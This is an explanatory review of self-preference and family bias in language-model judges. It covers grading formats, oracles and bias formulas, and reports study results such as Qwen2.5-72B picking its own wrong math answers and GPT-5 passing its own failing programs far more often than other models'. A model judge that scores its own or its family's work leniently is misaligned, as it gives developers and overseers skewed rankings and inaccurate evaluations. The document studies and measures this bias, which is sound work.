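# Self-preference and model-family bias in language model judges

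## How language models grade other models, and what counts as bias

A language model judge is a language model that grades or compares answers, usually those of other language models. Developers use judges to rank models, select training data and decide whether a new version beats the old one. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to choose its own answers or score them higher, whether or not they are better. Family preference is the extra credit a judge gives a candidate (a model whose answers it is grading) from its own developer's line of models, compared with what other judges give the same candidate. If either effect is large, a ranking of models depends in part on who built the judge.

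Developers use language models as judges because many answers are hard to grade. A program can run code against tests or check a multiple-choice answer cheaply and in the same way every time. It can do little to grade a summary or a piece of medical advice, because two good answers may have few phrases in common. Human experts can grade these answers, but *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) points out that experts are too slow and expensive for continuous testing, so developers mostly use them to calibrate cheaper methods. A language model judge can grade free-form text at closer to a program's cost, but its biases affect its scores.

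A typical judge is a language model prompted to grade. Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, write the procedure as p ← LLM(C ⊗ x), where x is the material to grade, C is the prompt around it, ⊗ joins the two and p is the verdict. The prompt specifies the model's role, the grading criteria and the format of the reply. Some developers train models specially for grading, but an ordinary chat model can also do the job, so the same model can be both judge and candidate in one test.

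Judge bias becomes a pressing concern when the judge's developer has a stake in the result. Suppose two rival states agree to test each other's models. Each keeps its questions secret so that the other can't train on them, and the answers are too many and too open-ended for a joint panel of people to read. A judge model has to grade them, and quite possibly a developer in one of the two states built it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes hardware that could host such a test, a sealed environment on a chip that runs only code both sides have approved and gives neither side access to sensitive data. The paper also warns that existing chips may not withstand a well-resourced state and that the science of evaluation is immature. Governments are still moving in this direction. In November 2026 the United States and China were preparing a dialogue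 in Shenzhen to share testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Later that month, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) explored how the two countries could verify each other's commitments.

### Four formats

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) includes an arithmetic question that shows how much the format matters. Benjamin buys five novels at $20 each, three history books at $30 each and two philosophy books at $45 each. The correct total is $280, but one candidate answered $115 and another $295.

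In a comparison, the judge sees the question and two answers, and picks the better one or declares a tie. Comparisons can bring out small differences in quality, but ten candidates make 45 pairs to judge for every question. In one comparison, GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, picked an answer of $295 and called it correct. It had worked out the three subtotals correctly (100, 90 and 90) but wrote that they add up to 295. When the researchers gave GPT-4 the question alone, it answered 280, so they concluded that the candidates' answers had misled it.

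In scoring, the judge sees one answer and returns a number. Zheng and colleagues used a scale of 1 to 10, on which the $295 answer might get a 3 because it is clear but wrong. Ten candidates need only ten gradings per question. But the judge may miss a subtle difference between two answers, and absolute scores are likely to shift more than comparisons when someone uses a different judge.

A checklist replaces the overall impression with yes-or-no criteria. The grading prompt in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) includes an example in which a user asks for a sentence in all lower case, the model replies "Here is a sentence", and the criterion is that the sentence is all in lower case. The right verdict is no, because of the capital H. Real checklists are much longer. HealthBench, a benchmark for medical chat assistants,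 has 48,562 criteria for 5,000 test cases. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of how to grade written law exams, found that criteria written for the particular task do more than anything else to bring judges into line with human graders. However, *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that a judge's verdict on one criterion can shift with the other criteria it assesses in the same prompt.

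Finally, the judge can be given an answer key of reference answers or grading criteria. With $280 in the key, both bookshop answers are plainly wrong. Zheng and colleagues measured the benefit on ten mathematics questions, showing each pair of answers in both orders. With the ordinary prompt, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 judgments. Telling it to solve the problem first cut that to 6, and giving it a reference solution cut it to 3. GPT-4 had written the reference solution itself, in a separate step, so a key of this kind is no better than the model that wrote it. A key also can't list every acceptable answer to an open question, a limit Nagl raises about law exams.

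These formats can be combined, as in the bookshop test with a key, which was also a comparison. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) notes that most research on judge reliability has used comparisons. A bias that is strong in comparisons may be weaker when the judge checks an answer against fixed criteria.

### Checking the judge

To find out whether a judge is wrong, a researcher needs an oracle, which is a standard that doesn't depend on the judge. It might be a program that runs the candidate's code, a known answer, or labels from people. The researcher uses the oracle to check the judge, whereas an answer key is something the judge uses to grade. The lower-case example has a perfect oracle, since a few lines of code can look for capitals. Pombal and colleagues used this kind of check for part of their work, with a benchmark of 541 prompts that contain instructions such as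 "no commas".

Human labels are a less reliable ground truth. Nagl cites a 1968 study in which 17 American law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. A single professor's grades had a reliability of 0.58, where 1 is perfect, and the average of all 17 had a reliability of 0.96. When a model judge disagrees with one human grader, the human may well be wrong, so the usual remedy is to average several graders.

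With an oracle in hand, the most useful number is often the false-pass rate:

false-pass rate = wrong answers that the judge marks as right ÷ all wrong answers

If a candidate gets 50 questions wrong and the judge passes 10 of those answers, the judge's rate of passing wrong answers is 20%. Pombal and colleagues stress that a high rate for the judge's own answers does not by itself show self-preference, because the judge may be equally lenient towards every model. A judge that passes 30% of its own wrong answers and 30% of other models' is lenient, while one that passes 30% of its own and 20% of other models' favours itself.

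A model family is a set of models from one developer that share a line of design and training, such as Google's Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 3 12B. The boundaries between families are unclear because developers train models on the output of other developers' models and on much of the same public text. Pombal and colleagues therefore suspect that most models are related to some degree, and they say that how to measure this is an open question.

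### Error, leniency and favour

Suppose an oracle gives candidate A 7 out of 10 on each of four questions and gives candidate B 6 on each. The invented scores below illustrate different ways that judges can err.

| Judge | Scores for A | Scores for B | Winner on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 7, 7, 7, 7 (average 7) | 6, 6, 6, 6 (average 6) | A |
| Random error | 8, 5, 8, 7 (average 7) | 5, 8, 6, 5 (average 6) | A |
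| Lenient by 2 points | 9, 9, 9, 9 (average 9) | 8, 8, 8, 8 (average 8) | A |
| Favours B by 2 points | 7, 7, 7, 7 (average 7) | 8, 8, 8, 8 (average 8) | B |

Random error makes B win the second question by 8 to 5, but such errors fall in both directions and tend to average out. In the table they cancel exactly, which real errors won't do over four questions. If each score misses by about 2 points (one standard deviation) and the misses are independent, the gap between the two averages has a standard deviation of 2√2/√n points, where n is the number of questions. That is 1.4 points for four questions and 0.14 for four hundred, so random error can easily hide a true gap of one point in the short test but is unlikely to in the long one. Favour doesn't average out. Two points of favour towards the weaker model still raise its average by two points after four hundred questions, and they reverse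 the result whenever the real gap is smaller than that.

A lenient judge raises both candidates' scores equally, so the gap between them doesn't change. In a direct comparison, leniency has no effect on the scores. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) treats each comparison as one point that the judge divides between two candidates, so lenient and harsh judges give out the same total.

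This protection holds only when the same judge marks both candidates. If a strict judge lowers A's score from 7 to 6 and a lenient judge raises B's from 6 to 7, B wins although neither judge favours either candidate. Two states would have this problem if each marked the other's model with a judge it had built itself. Leniency also matters when a model has to reach a fixed score. With a pass mark of 8, the lenient judge in the table passes both candidates, while the exact judge fails both.

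Judges differ in strictness. When Fu and Liu showed five judges only correct answers, the share each accepted on a question-answering task in eleven languages ranged from 79% to 98%. A judge that accepted everything would get 100% on this test, so the figures measure strictness better than skill. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) gives a good example of leniency without favouritism. Two judges scored, from 0 to 1, how well four models described circuits inside neural networks. Google's Gemini judge gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 a score of 0.58, while the GPT-5.4 judge gave it 0.48. Gemini's own descriptions got 0.67 from the Gemini judge and 0.60 from the GPT-5.4 judge. Compared with the GPT-5.4 judge, the Gemini judge was therefore more generous to GPT-5.4 (by 0.10) than to Gemini (by 0.07). The two judges ranked the four models in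 almost the same order, differing only on the top two, which were 0.01 apart.

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, put all of this into one equation. Leaving out its constants, it reads:

judge's score = leniency + β × oracle's score + γ (if the answer is the judge's own) + λ (if it comes from a relative) + random error

Here β measures how closely the judge's scores follow real quality, γ measures self-preference and λ measures family preference. In their illustration, β is 0.8, γ is 0.25 and the other terms are zero. An answer of quality 0.5 then scores 0.65 if the judge wrote it and 0.40 if an unrelated model did. The unrelated model's answer would need a quality of about 0.81 to score 0.65.

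The oracle's score is the term people are most tempted to leave out, but without it a fair judge can look biased and a biased judge can look fair. A fair judge whose own answers are better will score them higher. With the same β and γ, a biased judge can give nearly equal scores to answers of very different quality, such as 0.41 to its own answer of quality 0.2 and 0.40 to an unrelated model's answer of quality 0.5.

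### The MT-Bench study

Researchers have known about these problems for about as long as they have used judges widely. Zheng and colleagues built MT-Bench in 2023 from 80 questions, each with a follow-up, in eight areas from writing to mathematics. GPT-4, other model judges and 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared six models' answers. On first-turn answers, leaving out ties, GPT-4 agreed with the human voters 85% of the time, while the humans agreed with one another 81% of the time. This result did much to win acceptance for model judges, but it makes them look somewhat better than they are. Agreement fell to 66% and 63% when ties were included and verdicts that flipped with the order of the answers were counted as ties.

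The same paper named three biases. To test for position bias, the researchers swapped the order of two similar answers, and GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases. To test for what they called verbosity bias, they took 23 answers containing numbered lists and added a reworded copy of each list to its answer. Claude-v1, an early model from Anthropic, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version in 21 of the 23 cases, while GPT-4 did so in 2.

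There was much less evidence for the third, self-enhancement bias, a term borrowed from social psychology for what is now usually called self-preference. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than the human voters did, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher. But GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, and the judges also favoured some models other than themselves. Because the data were limited and the differences small, Zheng and colleagues wrote that they could not determine whether the bias existed.

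That was the right reading, I would say of the numbers alone, and the scores published at the time don't improve on it.

 

*Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023), from LMSYS, the group behind MT-Bench, listed MT-Bench scores assigned by GPT-4 beside ratings from public votes. GPT-4 scored GPT-3.5, a model from its own family, slightly above Claude-v1, by 7.94 to 7.90. The public put Claude-v1 ahead by 48 rating points, which corresponds to winning about 57% of head-to-head votes. The difference is consistent with family preference, but only weak evidence for it, because the public voted on different questions and a gap of 0.04 on a ten-point scale is very small. *InspectorRAGet* (2024) reanalyzed the MT-Bench votes and found that GPT-4 slightly preferred its own answers. It also found that both model judges and humans tended to prefer longer answers, and it had no new way to separate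 the effect of length from self-preference.

More recent evidence points more firmly towards self-preference. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), seven of eight judges favoured their own answers to medical questions without being told who wrote them. Zheng and colleagues could not isolate self-preference because it is hard to rewrite an answer in another model's style without also changing its quality. Position and length are easier to test, since a researcher can swap two answers or pad one of them and leave everything else the same. Later researchers have mostly left the answers unchanged and used an oracle to measure their quality.

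## When preferring one's own answer is a bias

A strong model that judges its own answers should often prefer them, because they are often better. Qwen2.5-72B, a large open model from Alibaba, compared its solutions to 500 mathematics problems with those of the much smaller Mistral 7B and chose its own 86% of the time. It chose its own only 16% of the time when comparing them with solutions from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Neither figure shows whether the judge was fair, since that depends on which solutions were right.

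Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, obtained these figures with tasks whose answers can be checked reliably. MATH500 contains mathematics problems with known answers, MMLU contains multiple-choice questions about facts, and MBPP+ asks for short programs that can be run against tests. The 11 judges came from three families (Qwen2.5, Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma 2) and had between 3 and 72 billion parameters. Each compared its own answers with those of the same seven rivals, which ranged from Llama 3.2 1B to GPT-4o. The researchers showed each judge every pair in both orders, without the models' names, and recorded a tie if it picked a different winner each time.

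The simplest measure of what the judges did is the self-preference ratio:

self-preference ratio = comparisons in which the judge picks its own answer ÷ all its comparisons

On MATH500, the ratio was 55% for Qwen2.5-72B and under 2% for Qwen2.5-3B. Across the 11 judges, it rose with the judge's own benchmark score, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.82 on the three tasks. Perfectly fair judges would also produce a strong correlation, so the ratio is a poor measure of bias.

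### Deserved and harmful choices

To separate merit from bias, Chen, Wei and colleagues looked only at comparisons in which exactly one of the two answers was right. They then calculated two rates:

deserved share = times the judge picks its own right answer ÷ times it picks its own answer

harmful self-preference rate = times the judge picks its own wrong answer ÷ times only the rival is right

The deserved share on MATH500 was 97.3% for Qwen2.5-72B and 96.6% for Llama 3.3 70B. On the other two tasks, it was between 81% and 89% for both judges. Their preference for their own answers was therefore usually justified. But when Qwen2.5-72B got a mathematics problem wrong and its rival got it right, the judge still chose its own answer 86% of the time.

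These results are compatible because the two rates have different denominators. Suppose the judge alone solves 200 problems and the rival alone solves 7. If the judge picks its own answer on 198 of the 200 and on 6 of the 7, then 198 of the 204 times it picks its own answer, that choice is correct (97%). It has also rejected the rival's correct answer on 6 of 7 problems (86%).

The deserved share is high partly because most of the rivals were weak. Against GPT-4o on MMLU, Qwen2.5-72B's deserved share was only 45%, so it was wrong more often than right when it chose its own answer. A figure like 97% therefore offers little reassurance about comparisons between models of similar quality, which are what people mostly need a judge for.

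The 86% may also mislead, because it is an average that gives seven rivals equal weight. The rate was 100% against the five weaker rivals, but 53% against GPT-4o and 50% against Mistral Small. A model with 72 billion parameters seldom fails a problem that a model with one billion solves, so each 100% rate is probably based on a handful of problems.

Chen, Wei and colleagues also found that stronger models had higher harmful rates, and suggest that such models are more confident in their answers even when wrong. The pattern is uneven. On MATH500 the two 70-billion-parameter Llama judges had rates of 34% and 39%, well below the 58% of Qwen2.5-3B. On MMLU, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5-72B both came out at 73%. I

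would put more weight on the differences between families and tasks than on a general law about strength.

### Splitting the bias into two parts

Harmful choices are only half of the account, because a judge can also fail to recognise its own good work. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, combine both kinds of error in one formula. It uses the probability that the judge gives to each verdict, and it has three ingredients:

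- Acc is the share of comparisons in which the judge's own answer is the better one, according to the oracle.
- LSP (legitimate self-preference) is the judge's average probability of voting for its own answer when that answer is better.
- ILSP (illegitimate self-preference) is the same probability when its own answer is worse.

The judge's average vote for itself is Acc × LSP + (1 − Acc) × ILSP. A perfect judge's would be Acc. Subtracting one from the other gives:

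bias = (1 − Acc) × ILSP − Acc × (1 − LSP)

The bias is the share of comparisons in which the judge wrongly picks its own answer, minus the share in which it wrongly picks the other answer. Suppose a judge's own answer is better in 60% of comparisons, and the judge picks it 90% of the time when it is better and 50% of the time when it is worse. The judge wrongly picks its own answer in 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% of comparisons and wrongly picks the other answer in 0.6 × 0.1 = 6%. The bias is therefore 14 percentage points, and the judge picks its own answer in 74% of comparisons instead of 60%.

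The two terms can cancel. With Acc at 0.8, LSP at 0.9 and ILSP at 0.4, each term is 0.08 and the total is zero, even though the judge prefers its own answer in 40% of the cases where that answer is worse. Roytburg and colleagues focus on ILSP for this reason.

The formula also assigns a bias to a judge that flips a coin, even though such a judge has no preference for its own answers. Its LSP and ILSP are both 0.5, so its bias is 0.5 − Acc. That gives +0.40 for a weak model that deserves to win 10% of its comparisons and −0.40 for a strong one that deserves to win 90%.

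### Swapping in another model's wrong answer

Real judges may behave somewhat like that coin on the questions ILSP covers. It includes only questions on which the judge's own answer was the worse one, and the judge tends to find these hard. Roytburg and colleagues compare the judge to a student who couldn't work out the answer and now has to choose between two options. The student may guess, and would then pick their own wrong answer about half the time.

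Their control tests whether it matters who wrote the wrong answer:

1. Take a question that the judge got wrong and a reference model got right. Ask the judge to compare the two answers in both orders, and record its average probability of voting for its own.
2. Find other models that also got this question wrong.
3. Put one of their wrong answers in place of the judge's, keep the reference model's answer, and ask the judge again. If several substitutes are available, average the results.
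4. Subtract the second probability from the first. Repeat for every such question and test whether the average difference is above zero.

Suppose a judge votes for its own wrong answer with probability 0.55 and for two other models' wrong answers with probabilities 0.50 and 0.40. Only the excess over the other models' average, 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10, counts as self-preference.

Roytburg and colleagues applied the control to the tasks from four earlier studies, including the one by Chen, Wei and colleagues. The control removed about 90% of the measured self-preference over 37,448 pairs. The table gives some individual results, with the excess in percentage points. AlpacaEval is a set of open-ended instructions and XSUM is a set of news articles to summarise.

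| Judge and task | Votes for its own worse answer | Votes for other models' worse answers | Excess | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, MATH500 | 54.1% | 34.1% | 20.0 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, MMLU | 62.0% | 42.7% | 19.3 | 50 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, MMLU | 65.4% | 42.1% | 23.3 | 58 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, MATH500 | 21.4% | 25.2% | −3.8 | 50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AlpacaEval | 39.1% | 32.3% | 6.8 | 2,038 |
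| GPT-4, XSUM | 47.2% | 70.0% | −22.8 | 104 |

The 54.1% for Qwen2.5-72B is lower than the 86% above partly because it is an average of probabilities, while the 86% is based on final verdicts and gives every rival equal weight.

Results varied widely around the overall 90%. Of the 54 combinations of judge and task, 28 kept a statistically significant excess, while 21 fell to zero or below. On MATH500, 7 of the 11 judges were at or below zero. Among the 28 combinations that stayed significant, the average reduction was about 75%, though selecting only significant results probably understates the reduction. The excess was most consistent among the larger Qwen models and on MMLU. Self-preference therefore seems to be real in some judges and absent in others, and the uncorrected figures do not reliably distinguish between them.

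Strong judges make few mistakes, so the control has only small samples for them, such as the 20 cases for Qwen2.5-72B on MATH500. The control also treats two answers as equally bad if both lost to the same reference answer. That is reasonable for a wrong number, but one losing summary can be much better than another. GPT-4's result on XSUM may mean that it underrates its own summaries, or only that the substitutes, from models such as DeepSeek-V3, were better. The same problem could make a strong judge look biased if its losing answers are better than the substitutes.

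Some wrong answers look more plausible than others, so Roytburg and colleagues repeated the analysis on the three tasks with right answers, using only substitutes that had reached the same wrong final answer as the judge. Averaged over those tasks, the excess fell from 12.8 to 7.9 points for Qwen2.5-72B but rose from 4.4 to 13.5 for Llama 3.3 70B. Because both versions give the same wrong answer, the judge's belief in that answer can't explain an excess here, so the difference must come from the reasoning or the wording.

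Their second piece of evidence for guessing is weaker. They measured each judge's uncertainty with Shannon entropy, which is highest when a vote is split evenly. Judges were about as uncertain over their own wrong answers as over other models' (the correlation was 0.85). But entropy doesn't depend on which answer a judge favors. A judge that backs its own answer with probability 0.8 and another model's with probability 0.2 has the same entropy in both cases.

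### Why guessing still matters

A judge that guesses on hard questions can distort a ranking in its own favour. Suppose the judge and a rival are equally good, and each solves 20 questions that the other gets wrong. On the 20 that only the judge solved, it correctly picks its own answer every time. On the 20 that only the rival solved, it guesses, and picks its own wrong answer 10 times. The judge ends up with 30 wins and the rival with 10, whereas a judge that always picked the correct answer would give them 20 each.

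The swap-in control would show no self-preference in this case, because the judge would guess just as often about another model's wrong answer. The judge's own answers still have an advantage, because all of its mistakes are on questions it couldn't solve, where it has to guess, while many of the rival's mistakes are on questions the judge could solve. A third model would also guess on questions it couldn't solve, but those needn't be the ones either candidate got wrong.

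The right measure therefore depends on its purpose. To test whether a judge favours an answer because the judge wrote it, one needs a control like that of Roytburg and colleagues. To measure how far a ranking is off, one should leave the guesses in, as the bias formula does. In the example, Acc is 0.5, LSP is 1 and ILSP is 0.5, so the bias is 0.25. This equals the gap between the 75% of wins the judge awarded itself and the 50% it deserved.

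### Measuring bias when no answer is simply right

On open-ended tasks, researchers have to find a substitute for the oracle, and each substitute brings an assumption with it.

Spiliopoulou and colleagues collected 5,364 answers to 596 prompts from nine models released in 2023 and 2024, and had the same nine models judge them. Three trained annotators also scored each answer on six qualities, such as completeness and faithfulness to the source. The researchers then replaced the oracle's scores with the human scores in the equation described earlier and estimated γ, its self-preference term.

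They found that γ was positive for GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, close to zero for two older Claude models, and negative for Llama 3 8B, which was especially harsh on the faithfulness of its own answers. The effects were small, around 0.02 on a scale where most average scores lay between 0.90 and 1. But the gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was about as small, so a bias of this size could change which of them ranked higher. Most judges favoured themselves more on open-ended questions than on summaries.

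This method assumes that the human scores capture real quality. If a model's answers are better in some way that the judge detects and the annotators miss, the equation counts the difference as self-preference. All three annotators gave the same score 81% of the time, but mainly because most answers got high marks. Their agreement averaged only 0.28 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement (1 is perfect and 0 is chance). The method also assumes that incidental features, such as length, affect human and model scores in the same way. When Spiliopoulou and colleagues added length to the equation to test this, the estimates hardly changed. They also replaced the human scores with scores from models of other families and got similar results, which makes annotator error a less likely explanation.

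Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, replaced the humans with a panel of three models: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. None of the judges under test came from the same families. Their measure, which they call the DBG score, is a simple difference:

DBG score = win rate that the judge gives its own answers − win rate that the panel gives them

Their comparisons between Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3.1 70B show why the panel is useful. Qwen gave itself a win rate of 52.3%, Llama gave Qwen 50.0%, and the panel gave Qwen 54.5%. Qwen slightly underrated itself relative to the panel, although a comparison with Llama's judgments alone would have suggested mild self-preference.

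The DBG score is based on a standard model of comparisons. If δ is the quality of the judge's answer minus that of the rival's, a fair judge picks its own answer with probability σ(δ), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A judge with a bias of b picks it with probability σ(δ + b). The DBG score is the average of σ(δ + b) − σ(δ). For small biases, this is roughly the average bias multiplied by the average slope of σ, if the bias is not strongly related to δ.

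Because the slope varies, the same bias can produce very different scores. With b at 0.4 and two equally good answers, the judge picks its own 60% of the time instead of 50%, a difference of 10 points. If its answer is far better (δ = 3), the same bias raises the rate from 95.3% to 96.8%, only 1.5 points. Comparing two judges' DBG scores is therefore risky unless their rivals were about equally close to them in quality.

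The method also works only if the panel's own biases are small or cancel out. As a check, people compared 100 pairs of answers from two Llama models. They agreed with the panel on 74 pairs, and the overall win rates were close, at 63% from the people and 66% from the panel. A DBG score of two or three points is therefore no larger than the gap between the panel's win rate and the human one.

Chen, Wang and colleagues concluded that larger models are less biased. Their Qwen2.5 judges, each paired with Llama 3.1 70B on AlpacaEval, had a DBG score of 41.7 points at 0.5 billion parameters and 2.1 at 14 billion. Roytburg and colleagues applied their control to the same answers and found the opposite trend:

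| Qwen2.5 judge | DBG score | Votes for its own worse answer | Excess over other models' worse answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 41.7 | 49.8% | −0.2 |
| 14 billion | 2.1 | 24.9% | 9.2 |
| 32 billion | 2.6 | 22.3% | 11.9 |

The smallest judge was close to guessing. It voted for the worse answer about half the time, whether that answer was its own or another model's. Since its own answers seldom deserved to win, guessing alone gave it a very high DBG score. The larger judges made fewer mistakes, but a larger share of them depended on whose answer it was. Some of that difference could come from substitutes that were worse than the judges' own losing answers, so the increase with model size is less certain than the finding about the smallest judge. The larger models are still the better judges to choose here, because they vote for their own worse answers about half as often.

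### Equal answers and outside judges

A more direct way to control for quality is to compare only answers that are about equally good. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) did this for 20 models and 100 AlpacaEval prompts. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro first marked every answer out of 10, and two answers counted as equally good if their average marks were within 0.25. Each judge then compared its own answer with equally good answers from other models, in both orders, and the researchers counted how often it chose its own both times. As a baseline, they subtracted how often the judge chose a designated answer both times when comparing equally good answers from two other models.

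Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat chose itself in 74.1% of its comparisons, 30.7 points above its baseline of 43.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose itself in 19.3%, 22.9 points below its baseline of 42.2%. Of the 20 models, 8 favoured themselves, 9 did the reverse and 3 showed a difference close to zero. A difference near zero doesn't always mean that a judge is fair. Llama 3.2 3B had a rate of 0.7% both for itself and for the baseline, because it almost never gave the same verdict when the order of the answers changed.

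The findings here depend entirely on the marks from GPT-5 and Gemini, which had a correlation of only 0.66. On a sample chosen to be difficult, human experts agreed with about 80% of the decisions on whether two answers were equal. If both models underrate another model's answers and that model rates them accurately, its judgments will look like self-preference.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* instead holds the answer fixed and changes the judge. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba, all much newer than most of those above, answered 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight unlabelled answers to every question. The main measure is:

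rank bias = average rank from the seven outside judges − rank from the answer's own judge

If the other judges place an answer fifth on average and the judge that wrote it places it third, the rank bias is 2. By this measure, all eight judges favoured themselves, by an average of 1.22 places. This figure overstates the real shift because a judge that moves its own answer up pushes others down, which lowers the outside ranks used as the standard. If every judge moves its own answer up by k places, the measured bias averages k + k/7, so 1.22 corresponds to a real shift of about 1.07 places.

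Random guessing can't explain this result. A judge that ranked at random would put its own answer at 4.5 on average, which would look like favouritism if the answer was poor and harshness if it was good. In the medical test, the models that wrote the strongest and weakest answers both ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did. The measure assumes that the outside judges' average is a fair standard, so it can't show whether a judge that disagrees with them is wrong. A model may rank its own answer first because its answer and its ranking both favour a particular treatment, and sometimes that treatment will be correct.

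The two studies also differ on Anthropic's models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 marked its own answers down on AlpacaEval, while the later Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 favoured their own answers on the medical questions. The studies used different versions, tasks and measures, so a result for one judge on one task is weak evidence about the next version or another subject.

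## Self-preference when the judge has fixed criteria or an answer key

Most of the tests so far asked a judge which of several answers was better, which leaves room for taste. A checklist of yes-or-no criteria leaves less room, and an answer key usually leaves less still. Some judges favour their own answers even when a program could check every criterion, though the size of the effect varies greatly with the judge and the task. Researchers have found little sign of self-preference in judges that match short answers to a key, but they have rarely tested for it.

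### Criteria that a program can check

Pombal and colleagues had 12 models from Google, Meta, Alibaba, OpenAI and Anthropic answer the same prompts and then grade all the answers, one criterion at a time. Two of their three benchmarks, IFEval (the "no commas" benchmark mentioned earlier) and LiveCodeBench, have an oracle. They took 177 programming problems with 5,685 hidden tests from LiveCodeBench. Each test became a criterion, and the judge had to say whether a program would pass it. The third benchmark, HealthBench, has medical criteria written by people and no oracle.

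Their measure applies the idea of harmful self-preference to single criteria:

false-pass ratio = judge's false-pass rate on its own answers ÷ its average false-pass rate on unrelated models' answers

A "wrong answer" here is one that fails the criterion in question. A judge that is equally lenient towards every model has a ratio of 1. The denominator leaves out other models in the judge's family, because any preference for them would make self-preference look smaller. An asterisk in the table marks a ratio that differs from 1 by more than chance would readily explain.

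| Judge | IFEval | LiveCodeBench | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.03 | 1.54* | 1.16* |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.03 | 0.97 | 1.03* |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08* | 1.03 | 1.10* |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.05 | 1.17* | 0.80* |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 1.34* | 0.71* |
| Qwen 3 4B | 1.06 | 2.21* | 0.96* |
| Qwen 3 30B | 1.05 | 1.08 | 1.06* |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.30* | 0.83 | 1.12* |
| GPT-oss-120B | 1.30 | 5.97* | 1.00 |
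| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 20.15* | 1.54* |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.15 | 1.71* | 0.90* |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 1.78* | 0.93 |

On LiveCodeBench, eight of the 12 judges clearly favoured their own programs. GPT-5's ratio was extreme, and most of the others were below 2.

The IFEval ratios are mostly close to 1, but this is weak evidence of fairness. Gemma 3 4B passed 98.6% of its own failures and 95.8% of unrelated models' failures, so its ratio could not have exceeded about 1.04 even if it had passed all of its own. The better judges could have had higher ratios, but they had too few failures of their own to measure a bias. For example, GPT-5's ratio of 1.47 comes from 7 false passes among 32 of its own failures.

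On IFEval, Pombal and colleagues also tried other formats with the nine openly available models. Self-preference was much stronger when the judge compared two answers than when it checked criteria. Scoring a single answer produced about as little self-preference as using a checklist. More reasoning didn't reduce self-preference in either of the two judges they tested. Raising Claude Sonnet 4.5's reasoning effort from the default to high increased its share of correct verdicts from 84% to 92%, but its self-preference ratio also rose, from 0.98 to 1.63. The extra reasoning presumably removed more of its mistakes about other models' answers than about its own.

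### Why a large ratio can mean a small score change

A false pass can only happen on a wrong answer, so a candidate that is nearly always right has little to gain from one. The candidate's measured score is:

measured score = share truly right × pass rate for right answers + share truly wrong × false-pass rate

Suppose a judge model grades its own answers and a rival model's, and each model is right on 60% of questions. The judge passes 98% of right answers from either model, but it also passes 8% of its own wrong answers and 5% of the rival's. The judge scores itself at 0.6 × 98% + 0.4 × 8% = 62.0% and the rival at 0.6 × 98% + 0.4 × 5% = 60.8%, a gap of 1.2 points between equally accurate models. A rival that was right on 61% of questions would still score lower than the judge.

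The false gap is the share of wrong answers times the difference between the two false-pass rates (here 0.4 × 3 points). It therefore grows as both models get more questions wrong, even though the ratio stays at 1.6 throughout:

| Both models truly right on | Rival's score | Score of the judge's own model | False gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 88.7% | 89.0% | 0.3 points |
| 60% | 60.8% | 62.0% | 1.2 points |
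| 30% | 32.9% | 35.0% | 2.1 points |
| 10% | 14.3% | 17.0% | 2.7 points |

The ratio also doesn't show the false-pass rates themselves, which Pombal and colleagues give in an appendix. The next table lists them for six judges on LiveCodeBench. The last column shows how much more credit each judge gave its own programs than it would have given if it had graded them as leniently as unrelated models' programs. This extra credit is calculated from the published counts as a share of all 5,685 tests.

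| Judge | Tests its own programs failed | False-pass rate, own | False-pass rate, unrelated | Ratio | Extra credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 337 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.2 | 2.1 points |
| GPT-oss-120B | 578 | 19.9% | 3.3% | 6.0 | 1.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 853 | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 1,849 | 28.8% | 13.0% | 2.2 | 5.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2,095 | 77.8% | 57.9% | 1.3 | 7.3 |
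| Qwen 3 235B | 953 | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.8 | −0.2 |

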